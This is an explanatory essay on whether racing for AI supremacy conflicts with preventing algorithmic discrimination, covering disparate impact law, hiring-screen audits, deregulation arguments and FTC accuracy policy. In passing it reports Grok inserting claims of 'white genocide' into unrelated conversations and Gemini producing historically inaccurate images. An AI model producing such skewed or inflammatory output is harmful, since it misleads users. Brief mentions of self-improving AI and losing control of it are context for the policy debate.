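# The race for AI supremacy and the risk of entrenching injustice

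## What the race is and how AI can entrench injustice

The "AI race" is the competition to build, own and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that learn from data to make predictions, produce text and software, or carry out tasks. Politicians and executives use the phrase for competition between countries and between companies. Many of them have also promised to pursue equity goals, which are that AI should not reproduce or worsen existing disadvantage and that its benefits should reach poorer people and countries.

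People disagree about whether one government or company can both try to win the AI race and prevent AI from entrenching injustice. Some think winning must come first because a country that falls behind in AI will have little say in how anyone uses it. Others think wanting to win makes the people who build, buy and regulate AI less willing to accept constraints on deployment, meaning any rule, test, contract term or promise that delays, limits or conditions the use of an AI system. They disagree partly because "race" can refer to several contests with different players and prizes.

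### Three contests under one name

The contest between states, mainly the United States and China, attracts the most attention. They compete for military strength, economic weight and influence over the technical standards that other countries adopt. The White House gave its 2025 strategy, America's AI Action Plan, the heading "Winning the Race". That same year, Senator Ted Cruz said when announcing a hearing that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the remark as an example of how American politicians use the rivalry to argue for light regulation. Scholars disagree about whether China's leaders see themselves as running the same race.

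The companies that build AI systems, known as developers, also race each other, competing for customers, investment, computer chips and a small pool of skilled researchers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces an argument that the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is in practice a race between "predominantly US-headquartered companies". Whether the race is viewed as one between companies or countries affects how regulation is judged. An American rule that binds every developer selling in the American market leaves their relative positions largely unchanged, although the paperwork burdens small firms more. The same rule looks like a bigger disadvantage to someone concerned about competition with China, because Chinese developers may not have to follow it at home.

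The pressure also reaches deployers, the organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. Charlotte Burrows once chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. In *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues), an essay collection from a civil rights coalition, she writes that corporate "fear of missing out" is particularly strong in employment, where automated systems now influence hiring, firing and pay. An employer in that position wants to avoid being the last in its industry to cut the cost of hiring.

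Governments also compare themselves with their peers. Britain's National AI Strategy of 2021, for example, was a ten-year plan to make the country a "global AI superpower". Indexes encourage this by ranking countries on private investment, research papers, computing capacity and numbers of AI companies. In practice, a mid-sized country may be competing with its neighbours for a data centre or a company headquarters, and one way to attract it is to promise light regulation.

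### Race framing and race dynamic

In each of these contests, talk of a race may not match what the competitors do. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), were early to treat the two separately. They assessed the risks of both a race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the narrative also reflected real shifts in strategy, such as the competition between industry research groups for talent and China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration.

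Race framing means describing AI development as a contest that one side will win, whether or not such a contest exists. A race dynamic occurs when actors speed up or drop precautions because they expect rivals to do so. Either can occur without the other. For example, a legislator can cite competition with China to defeat a tenant-screening bill that has no bearing on any Chinese developer. Two companies can also shorten testing to beat each other to a release without ever using the word "race".

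Describing AI development as a race may also create one. In 2019 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the argument that the perception of a race is more dangerous than falling behind, because it leads every country to rush unsafe systems into use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a similar warning about AI far beyond human ability. It says that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the American narrative of a race takes hold. Both are predictions about how governments would react. Evidence of a race dynamic has to show that someone dropped a precaution because of a rival, since a tight budget, a change of government or a sincere belief that a rule is bad can lead to the same decision.

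### Why rank and fairness are different kinds of goal

Being first is a positional goal, one defined by rank, so a party can reach it only if others do not. Suppose country A scores 60 on an index of AI strength and country B scores 58. Five years later, A scores 70 and B scores 75. A has lost first place, even though everyone there may have better medical care and higher pay than before. A's government could have kept the lead with worse results for its own people, as long as B's score stayed lower.

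Countries can pursue equity without competing with each other. If lenders in country A stop refusing loans to people who would have repaid them, nobody in country B has to lose a loan. Fairness does involve comparison, since a disparity is a difference between groups, but all countries can close their disparities at the same time, whereas only one can be first in the AI race. Sharing scarce inputs is closer to a contest, because an advanced chip in one country's data centre is unavailable to another's.

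Rankings also omit harms that careful testing could prevent. If an agency spends a month checking whether a new benefits system wrongly cuts off disabled claimants, the check delays the system's release and perhaps, eventually, lowers the country's rank. But an index of investment and computing power doesn't count wrongly refused loans, and the applicants may never learn that a model played a part. Winning and fairness don't necessarily conflict, since a leading country could spend some of its gains on careful testing. However, an official who looks only at rank will see the delays from testing without seeing its benefits.

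### How AI entrenches injustice

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system causes worse treatment or outcomes for a legally protected group. It usually begins with the records used to build the system. A developer collects past cases, labels each with its outcome, and has a program find patterns that predict the outcome. If the people who made the earlier decisions discriminated, the records contain the results of that discrimination, and the program cannot distinguish them from the results of merit.

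*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines pymetrics, a vendor whose models depend directly on whom a client has hired before. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of success, and random profiles from its own database as examples of the opposite. The resulting model favours applicants who play like current employees. If earlier managers hired few Black engineers, few of the examples of success will come from Black engineers.

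Removing race or sex from the data does not solve the problem, because other variables can act as proxies for them. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender whose model predicts default without data on race. The model associates higher default rates with shopping at certain retailers, holding accounts at certain banks or living in certain census tracts. Those facts predict default partly because residential segregation, unequal inheritance and unequal access to mainstream credit have tied race to where people live and shop. The prediction may well be accurate, so the harm is difficult to treat as a technical fault.

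Predictions can then affect the data used to make the next predictions. Suppose two police districts have the same number of drug offences, but officers have patrolled district A more heavily, so 60 of last year's 100 arrests came from A and 40 from B. A program now recommends patrols in proportion to past arrests, and A receives 60% of them. Officers find more drug offences where they patrol more, so about 60 of the next 100 arrests again come from A. The forecast appears correct each year, and no one can tell from the arrest data that the two districts have the same number of offences. If commanders instead send every spare patrol to the top-ranked district, A's share of arrests grows. This feedback loop is weaker for crimes such as burglary, which victims report regardless of where officers patrol.

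Biased screening software can do more damage than a prejudiced manager, who affects one office, because a single vendor can screen for hundreds. The pymetrics data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, and 42 of the models served more than one employer. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% failed the screen for all ten, which is more than chance would produce. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found that rejections by different employers looked statistically independent. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiment covered entry-level jobs and counted callbacks from employers.

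When pymetrics, the shared vendor, ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. But people apply to only a handful of jobs. In a simulation where applicants tried a wider but realistic set of positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing every screen below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

An AI system is hard to remove once an institution relies on it. The employer or agency moves or dismisses the staff who used to read the files, other software comes to depend on the system's scores, and managers set targets based on its speed. Going back means hiring and training people while cases pile up. The institution also has little evidence for going back, because it sees how accepted applicants turned out but not how rejected ones would have done. Rushing deployment is therefore riskier here than for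 a product that users can stop buying, because a flaw that takes weeks to correct before deployment can last for years afterwards.

Human decision-makers discriminate too. The experiment with invented applications found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. Banks and colleagues expect AI to reduce racial disparities in some areas and produce them in others. Whether an AI system makes things worse depends on what it replaced, and finding out requires measuring its results.

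### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The usual terms for that measurement come from American law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when an employer instructs a program to mark down women. Disparate impact means that a rule or system that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent.

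The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). The company required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass a standardised intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that they violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on employment discrimination, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Banks and colleagues consider disparate impact the main legal route for challenging disparities that AI produces, because a program has no intentions and those of its developer or deployer are very hard to prove.

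In 1991, Congress wrote the steps of a disparate impact claim into Title VII. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

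The two prohibitions can conflict. New Haven, Connecticut, once gave its firefighters a promotion exam and then promoted nobody after white candidates outscored the others, saying it feared a disparate impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court sided with the firefighters who sued and treated discarding the results as disparate treatment. Banks and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, an employer who retrains a screening model to narrow a racial gap could be accused of discrimination.

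### The four-fifths test

To decide which disparities deserve attention, investigators can use guidelines that the EEOC (1978) and three other federal bodies adopted together. The guidelines compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, their term for this kind of disparity.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an automated screen, and 60 men and 40 women pass. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, and their ratio is 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67. That is below the 0.8 threshold, so the screen fails the test. It would have met the threshold if 48 women had passed.

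The guidelines also allow for chance. With 100 people in each group, a gap of this size gives a *z*-score of about 2.8, well above the conventional threshold of 1.96. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women had passed, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the *z*-score would be only about 0.9, and an investigator might attribute the difference to the small sample. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact when the difference is both statistically and practically significant. An employer whose screen fails the test may still be able to justify it. The ratio is only one measure of fairness, and different measures can conflict.

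The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) explains how existing requirements may apply to AI hiring tools. The pymetrics study shows how much an audit's result depends on the way the auditor applies those requirements. Every racial group passed when all positions were combined. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as they believe the guidelines require, and corrected for the false alarms expected from hundreds of tests.

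| Group | Recommended, all positions | Ratio to the highest rate | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to positions that failed for their group. If they had been recommended for those positions at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. The disparity arose even though the games included no questions about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The figures cover only applicants who stated their race, about 40% of the total, and Bommasani and colleagues think the true number of affected applications is higher. The results show a disparity, but not which step in the process produced it or whether the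 employers could have justified it.

### Where the test stands in late 2026

The federal government now opposes the framework behind the test. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact liability as far as possible. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion published on June 9, 2026 by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, declares the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional. It mainly argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it, as New Haven did. This constitutional argument does not depend on competition with China, so the opinion is poor evidence of pressure from the AI race, though it may still affect people whom AI systems screen.

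That effect could be large, because in the office's view an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Almost any screening model with some predictive value could meet that standard. The person suing would have to prove that an alternative works equally well, taking into account its cost and other burdens. Under such a rule, an employer could argue for keeping a system it already depends on because replacing it would be expensive.

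The opinion does not bind the courts, and it cannot repeal *Griggs* or the 1991 amendments. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick noted that private plaintiffs could still bring disparate impact claims and that courts continued to cite the guidelines. But the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC plans to rescind its version entirely, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The official timetable projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but the National Law Review noted that the agency had not yet issued one. If the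 EEOC rescinds its version, other agencies would still be free to interpret the guidelines as they wish.

Selection ratios also matter outside federal law. New York City's 2021 law on hiring algorithms relies on bias audits that compare them, but Bommasani and colleagues criticise the official guidance for not distinguishing results for single positions from results pooled across many employers. Employers also have discretion over whether the law covers them, which has limited its effect. The woman who failed the screen in the example above can still sue under Title VII and present the ratio of 0.67 in court, but she will probably get little help from the federal agency that wrote the test.

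## The case for winning first

The main argument for winning the AI race first is that the leading country will shape how people in much of the world use AI, so a country has to lead before it can secure fair AI. Most people who make this argument are American officials and executives worried about China. Their four reasons concern global standards, authoritarian rivals, economic growth and timing.

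### Reasons to put the lead first

The country that leads in AI may get to set the rules for it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", and criticizes Chinese companies for trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Such standards can directly affect fairness. For example, a police force can see whom a facial recognition system tends to misidentify if vendors have to report its error rate for each ethnic group, rather than only an overall rate. But a country that can set fair standards won't necessarily do so. The same plan recommends removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's framework for managing AI risks.

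Supporters also fear what an authoritarian winner would do. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that hostile governments had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech". He warned that partnering with such governments meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). When OpenAI (2025), the company behind ChatGPT, advised the White House on the plan, it contrasted "democratic AI", which it said should prevent governments from using AI to control their citizens, with the "autocratic, authoritarian AI" of the Chinese Communist Party.

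This is a serious argument on equity grounds. An applicant rejected by biased American software can sue, talk to a reporter and vote for someone who promises to change the law. A dissident or a member of a persecuted minority in a one-party state may have none of those options. But an American lead would not stop the Chinese government from using the systems it already has on its own population. It would matter more in countries choosing between American and Chinese suppliers, but it would help dissidents there only if American companies refused to sell the same surveillance tools.

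Growth and falling prices could help the poorest. Vance expected American workers to "reap the rewards with higher wages", and OpenAI estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today will cost a cent in two years, which could bring tutoring or medical advice to people who could never afford it. OpenAI was describing prices for users in general, though. Cheap AI also may not require an American victory. In a post reproduced in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, estimated that open-source models provide 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, and noted that China had "gone all-in" on them. A poor country might do best if the United States and China keep competing for its business.

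One argument for winning first is that a government can correct an unfair system later but may never recover a lost lead. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who criticizes this argument, summarizes it in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* as "win first, tidy up later". OpenAI told the White House that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and that state AI laws would help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. Senator Cruz used similar reasoning when he called for outracing China instead of adopting European-style rules. In January 2026, Sacks called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" to the United States, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos.

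### What winning means

Supporters disagree about what the United States is trying to win. Some think the winner will be whoever first builds artificial general intelligence or something more powerful. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described such an "entente" strategy in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* explains it, a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in exchange for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

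The entente is the most ambitious equity argument for winning because, if it worked, it would extend political rights to people who lack them. The argument also depends on the winners remaining democracies worth copying. Amodei later addressed this problem in *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder's summary, the essay's central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

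Trump's advisers have usually defined winning in more commercial terms. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, said that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Sacks said in Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* that if American companies have 80% of the market in five years, "it means we won", and that if Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has 80%, something has gone very wrong. Neither adviser was counting on a single decisive breakthrough. Krishnan has called the idea of imminent general AI "a distraction", and Sacks was glad that five American companies were competing at the frontier and none had a monopoly.

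These two goals lead to different policies. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Sacks has argued that Chinese AI running on American chips is better than China building its own chips.

How much an equity rule hinders progress also depends on the goal. A rule requiring audits of hiring software applies to employers and their suppliers, so it should barely delay a company trying to build general AI. It could matter more to a government that measures success by how widely people use American products, because it might slow sales. But the White House listed distrust and a lack of clear governance standards among the reasons that sectors such as health care have been slow to adopt AI.

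People can want America to win the AI race and still support regulation. President Biden said in a farewell address that America must lead in AI, and he also warned of new threats without safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Even the Action Plan includes federal tests of advanced models for security risks, and it would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The plan accepts these constraints on the view that the protection justifies the burden. Supporters of anti-discrimination rules can ask for those rules to be judged the same way.

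### What has to be true

Abiri calls the policy of giving up oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and identifies three premises behind it:

- **The lead lasts.** A temporary burst of deregulated speed opens a gap that rivals cannot quickly close.
- **Rules slow the leader.** Oversight costs developers enough time or money to affect the race.
- **The net effect on security is positive.** Getting there first adds more security than fast, lightly governed deployment takes away.

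The policy depends on all three premises. If rules barely slow development, for example, a government gains nothing by dropping them, however long a lead might last. The evidence on how much they slow it is disputed, and Abiri thinks well-designed rules can speed it up. The other two premises depend on how AI knowledge spreads and on what a government could do with a lead.

### How long a lead lasts

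The gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank quickly in 2024. Abiri cites figures from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, showing that the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MATH, a standard mathematics test, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 over roughly the same period. The test may explain part of that fall, since two models that get nearly everything right cannot differ by much. China narrowed the gap with far fewer resources. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity, and it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

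The United States still had a small lead over China in AI models in 2025. In March, OpenAI told the White House that America was ahead, and said that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, reasoned at best as well as several American models. The White House still described the United States as the global leader in models in its Action Plan in July.

American companies were therefore still ahead, but they had to keep improving to stay there. The Regulation Sacrifice requires a stronger lead than that, because it assumes that one period of extra speed produces an advantage that outlasts it.

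The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that such an advantage is unlikely. The White House compared AI with the space race, but they point out that the space race had a clear end, when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon. AI has no equivalent endpoint, because each side can keep improving after the other reaches a milestone.

They also think that a leader who speeds up often helps its rivals speed up too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Companies can also copy rivals through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million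 exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Some technological leads last. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few producers have kept their lead for decades in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. It requires huge investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to learn from a published paper. This helps the case for winning, because AI runs on those chips. A country with a nearly equal model but a tenth of the computing power can't serve as many customers or run as many copies. An American lead in market share could therefore outlast a lead in model quality. However, such a lead depends on chip factories, data centres and power stations, and cancelling bias audits doesn't produce any of these.

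The best argument that even a short lead could be decisive is that AI may become able to improve itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes how, once AI systems can do most AI research, better systems produce better successors and progress no longer depends on the number of human experts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of "mere months" could then be the difference between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond that level.

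A lead can become decisive even if the follower falls no further behind in time, because when progress speeds up, the leader makes more of it in the same period. Suppose the follower stays exactly three months behind. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(3/12), or about 1.19. If capability doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2³, or 8.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would accelerate so much. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and China is strong in electricity. In a later submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) put the generating capacity China added in 2024 at 429 gigawatts, more than eight times what the United States added. That is a little over a third of the US grid's capacity, so Arbel and Tokson appear to overstate the addition when they say it exceeded the entire US grid.

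For ordinary AI products, the evidence suggests that a lead in model quality doesn't last. That evidence can't settle what would happen with self-improving AI, because the argument about self-improvement is that progress would stop following past trends. Someone who expects that change soon has a reason to care about every month, but still has to show that the rule they want to drop would delay development by a month.

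### Whether winning adds security

The security argument draws on an old idea about deterrence, that a much stronger country rarely has to fight because weaker ones see no point in attacking it. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that AI could pose grave threats to national security within two to three years. He also argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries who don't share American values. If a hostile government could gain a decisive military advantage from AI, the people under its control could suffer far more harm than biased software causes Americans.

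Critics reply that trying to gain that advantage could cause a war. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. A government that saw this coming might attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. They also doubt that AI could disable China's nuclear forces, many of which are not connected to networks. In a reply to Amodei, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, also argues that the entente strategy is against American security interests.

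The rapid spread of knowledge also weakens the security case. Abiri argues that if rivals can match a new capability within months, a country that releases it without safeguards will soon face the same capability in hostile hands. Examples include cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. A country that builds AI far beyond human ability also gains nothing from being first if it cannot control the system, so people who expect a decisive victory must also assume that the winner stays in control.

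Arbel and Tokson still consider an American lead worth having, but not if it means skipping the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies receive. The threats in this debate come from weapons, hacking and loss of control. They are reasons for a government to secure its most powerful models, but they give it very little reason to stop checking whether a landlord's screening software rejects qualified Black tenants.

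### Whether unfair systems can wait

Postponing fairness makes sense if unfairness is easy to reverse and a lost lead is not. Software can make unfairness easier to reverse. A vendor that finds a bias in a shared hiring model can retrain the model and correct every client's decisions at once, which is much faster than changing the habits of thousands of managers.

Someone has to find the bias first, though, and the tests that would reveal it are among the constraints a government drops to save time. By the time anyone notices, the institution may already depend on the system. Retraining the model also comes too late for many of the people affected, such as someone who has already spent three years out of work.

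Whether dropping a rule is worthwhile depends on how long the lead and the harm last. Suppose dropping it raises a country's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, and the lead is worth 100 units of benefit a year. The missing rule causes 1 unit of harm a year, and removing the flawed systems takes ten years, so the total harm is 10 units. If the lead lasts 20 years, the expected gain is 0.02 × 100 × 20 = 40 units, which exceeds the harm, but if it lasts one year, the expected gain is only 2 units. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that one group's gains can cancel another group's losses, which many people would reject.

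The White House wants allies to build on American chips, models and applications. The official online summary of its *America's AI Action Plan* describes the aim as "an enduring global alliance". If customers found it expensive to switch, the American lead would last longer, but they would also find it expensive to replace an American system that turned out to discriminate. A supporter who relies on this lock-in to preserve the lead can't also assume that unfair systems will be easy to remove.

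If the race has no finish line, it is also unclear when a government that postpones a rule until it has won would adopt it. The government can give the same reason for delay every year, since its rivals will still be close behind.

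## The case that anti-bias rules distort AI

People who put winning the AI race first usually accept that rules against bias protect someone, but object to the delay these rules cause. The Trump administration goes further. It holds that liability for disparate impact is itself unjust because it pushes companies to treat people differently by race, and that correcting AI systems for bias makes them less accurate. If both claims are right, a country can drop such rules without becoming less fair, and doing so gives it an advantage over its rivals.

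### Why critics call disparate impact unjust

The April 2025 order "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy" told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. It also told them to reconsider pending cases and look for ways to override similar state protections, as Banks and colleagues note. In December 2025 the Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. In June 2026 its lawyers concluded that the federal law against lending discrimination doesn't create disparate impact liability.

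The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, defended the order in detail in August 2026, when it renounced all such claims in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. Like the Justice Department in its opinion on the 1978 guidelines, the FTC argues that fear of liability pushes companies to choose people partly by race. It adopts Justice Antonin Scalia's reasoning in the New Haven firefighters' case that if the government may not discriminate by race, it may not make employers do so either.

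The FTC also thinks the doctrine has no natural limit, because almost every standard affects some groups more than others. It cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that was important in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and who has not had to pay. A disparity may also begin outside the institution blamed for it, as when a fair test reflects unequal schooling. Fear of lawsuits can hurt poor people too. In a 2015 dissent that the FTC cites, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that housing agencies worried about disparate impact claims had rejected six of eight projects proposed by Houston's public housing authority.

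The argument depends on the claim that employers get little protection from showing that a practice is necessary for their business. If showing this does protect them, they can keep a useful test even when groups pass it at different rates. The unequal pass rates at pymetrics suggest that fear of liability doesn't always make employers equalise pass rates. But those data come from one vendor, and other employers may have abandoned useful tests without telling anyone.

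In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) applied the equal-protection argument to AI when it moved to join a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The state has since replaced the law. The department argued that it violated the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause in two ways. First, it required companies to prevent unintended disparities by race and sex, which on Scalia's reasoning they could do only by making decisions with race and sex in mind. Second, it exempted systems designed to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination", and so tolerated some discrimination while punishing the rest. The second objection is narrower, because a state could repeal the exemption and still require companies to test for bias.

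Banks and colleagues reply that race enters a human decision only when someone looks at a system's outcomes and picks a model that narrows the gap. If courts treat that choice as discrimination, a company that finds a disparity may be legally safer leaving it alone. Banks and colleagues fear that the Supreme Court's current reading of the Constitution threatens even voluntary corrections.

The dispute over anti-bias rules rests on a moral disagreement that measuring an AI system cannot settle. One side thinks the government wrongs people whenever it sorts them by race, while the other thinks sorting people to maintain a racial hierarchy is different from sorting them to dismantle one.

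### From "woke AI" to consumer deception

The claim about accuracy became federal policy on July 23, 2025, when Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It barred agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). Trump cited a real case in which an anti-bias measure made a model's output inaccurate. In early 2024, Google's Gemini responded to requests for historical pictures with images of racially diverse Vikings and American Founding Fathers, because its developers had tuned it to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where that made no sense.

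The order also listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas it objected to. Those objections are harder to defend as a concern for accuracy, since it takes research to determine whether either idea explains a particular disparity. Davis Canty (2025), in *The False Neutrality of Trump's 'Woke-Free' AI Plan*, argues that an algorithm told to ignore race and gender reproduces existing discrimination while "labeling those patterns as 'truth'". The question of which of two applicants deserves an interview may have no known answer, unlike the question of what George Washington looked like.

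The July order covered only what the government buys. In December 2025 Trump told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to AI's "truthful outputs". The agency responded on July 1, 2026, more than three months late, with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its legal theory runs as follows:

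1. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices, meaning those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choices.
2. AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's objectives.
3. Consumers therefore reasonably expect such answers, within the limits of the technology.
4. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other objective defeats that expectation. The FTC imagines a developer training a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question.
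5. The company can avoid liability by disclosing the objective, but the disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A sentence in the terms of service may not be enough.
6. Obeying a state law doesn't excuse hidden steering. If a state law requires a company to deceive its customers, federal law displaces it, which lawyers call preemption.

Hallucinations, the false statements AI models produce by mistake, don't count as deception under this theory, although a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they happen. The FTC is concerned that people will pay for a service that doesn't work as advertised or rely on worse answers, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026).

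Readers disagree about how far the theory goes. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that companies could face trouble for training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses. Moriarty (2026), a lawyer who once advised an FTC chair, reads the theory more narrowly in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. He points out that the legal analysis covers claims about a model, not the model's own statements. On his reading, a developer may give a chatbot any politics it likes, provided it doesn't lead customers to expect otherwise.

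The argument therefore depends mostly on the implied promise in step 2, which critics from different political camps reject. Sayyed (2026), in a comment for the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, argues that it departs from the FTC's own policy on deception. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, observe in a joint comment that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data about what consumers expect. The FTC's footnotes quote xAI selling Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic selling Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", which the groups take as different promises to different customers. EPIC (2026), a privacy research centre in Washington, counters that a reasonable person applying for a job or a loan expects the company to obey state law and not to discriminate.

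Step 5 also weakens step 6. A developer can comply with both state and federal law by correcting a model for bias as the state requires and telling users that it has done so. Sayyed and Moriarty both consider this a problem for the FTC's preemption argument. The agency could argue instead that state laws obstruct the purpose of the federal law. Arnold & Porter suggest it might say that such laws push developers to make changes too complicated to disclose properly. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this kind of preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was representing Virginia.

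The three digital rights groups also consider the proposal unconstitutional. They compare it to an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, so any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a disclaimer. A later administration could use the same power against answers about climate change or vaccines. The groups also suspect uneven enforcement, because the FTC took no action against xAI after an update led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That argument works well for a false advertisement, but less well if the only falsehood is a promise that the agency inferred.

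Before public comments closed on July 31, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups joined those asking the FTC to withdraw the statement. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal on August 31. Adopting it would not change the law, since a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give, according to *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP. It could still change companies' behaviour, because an FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court.

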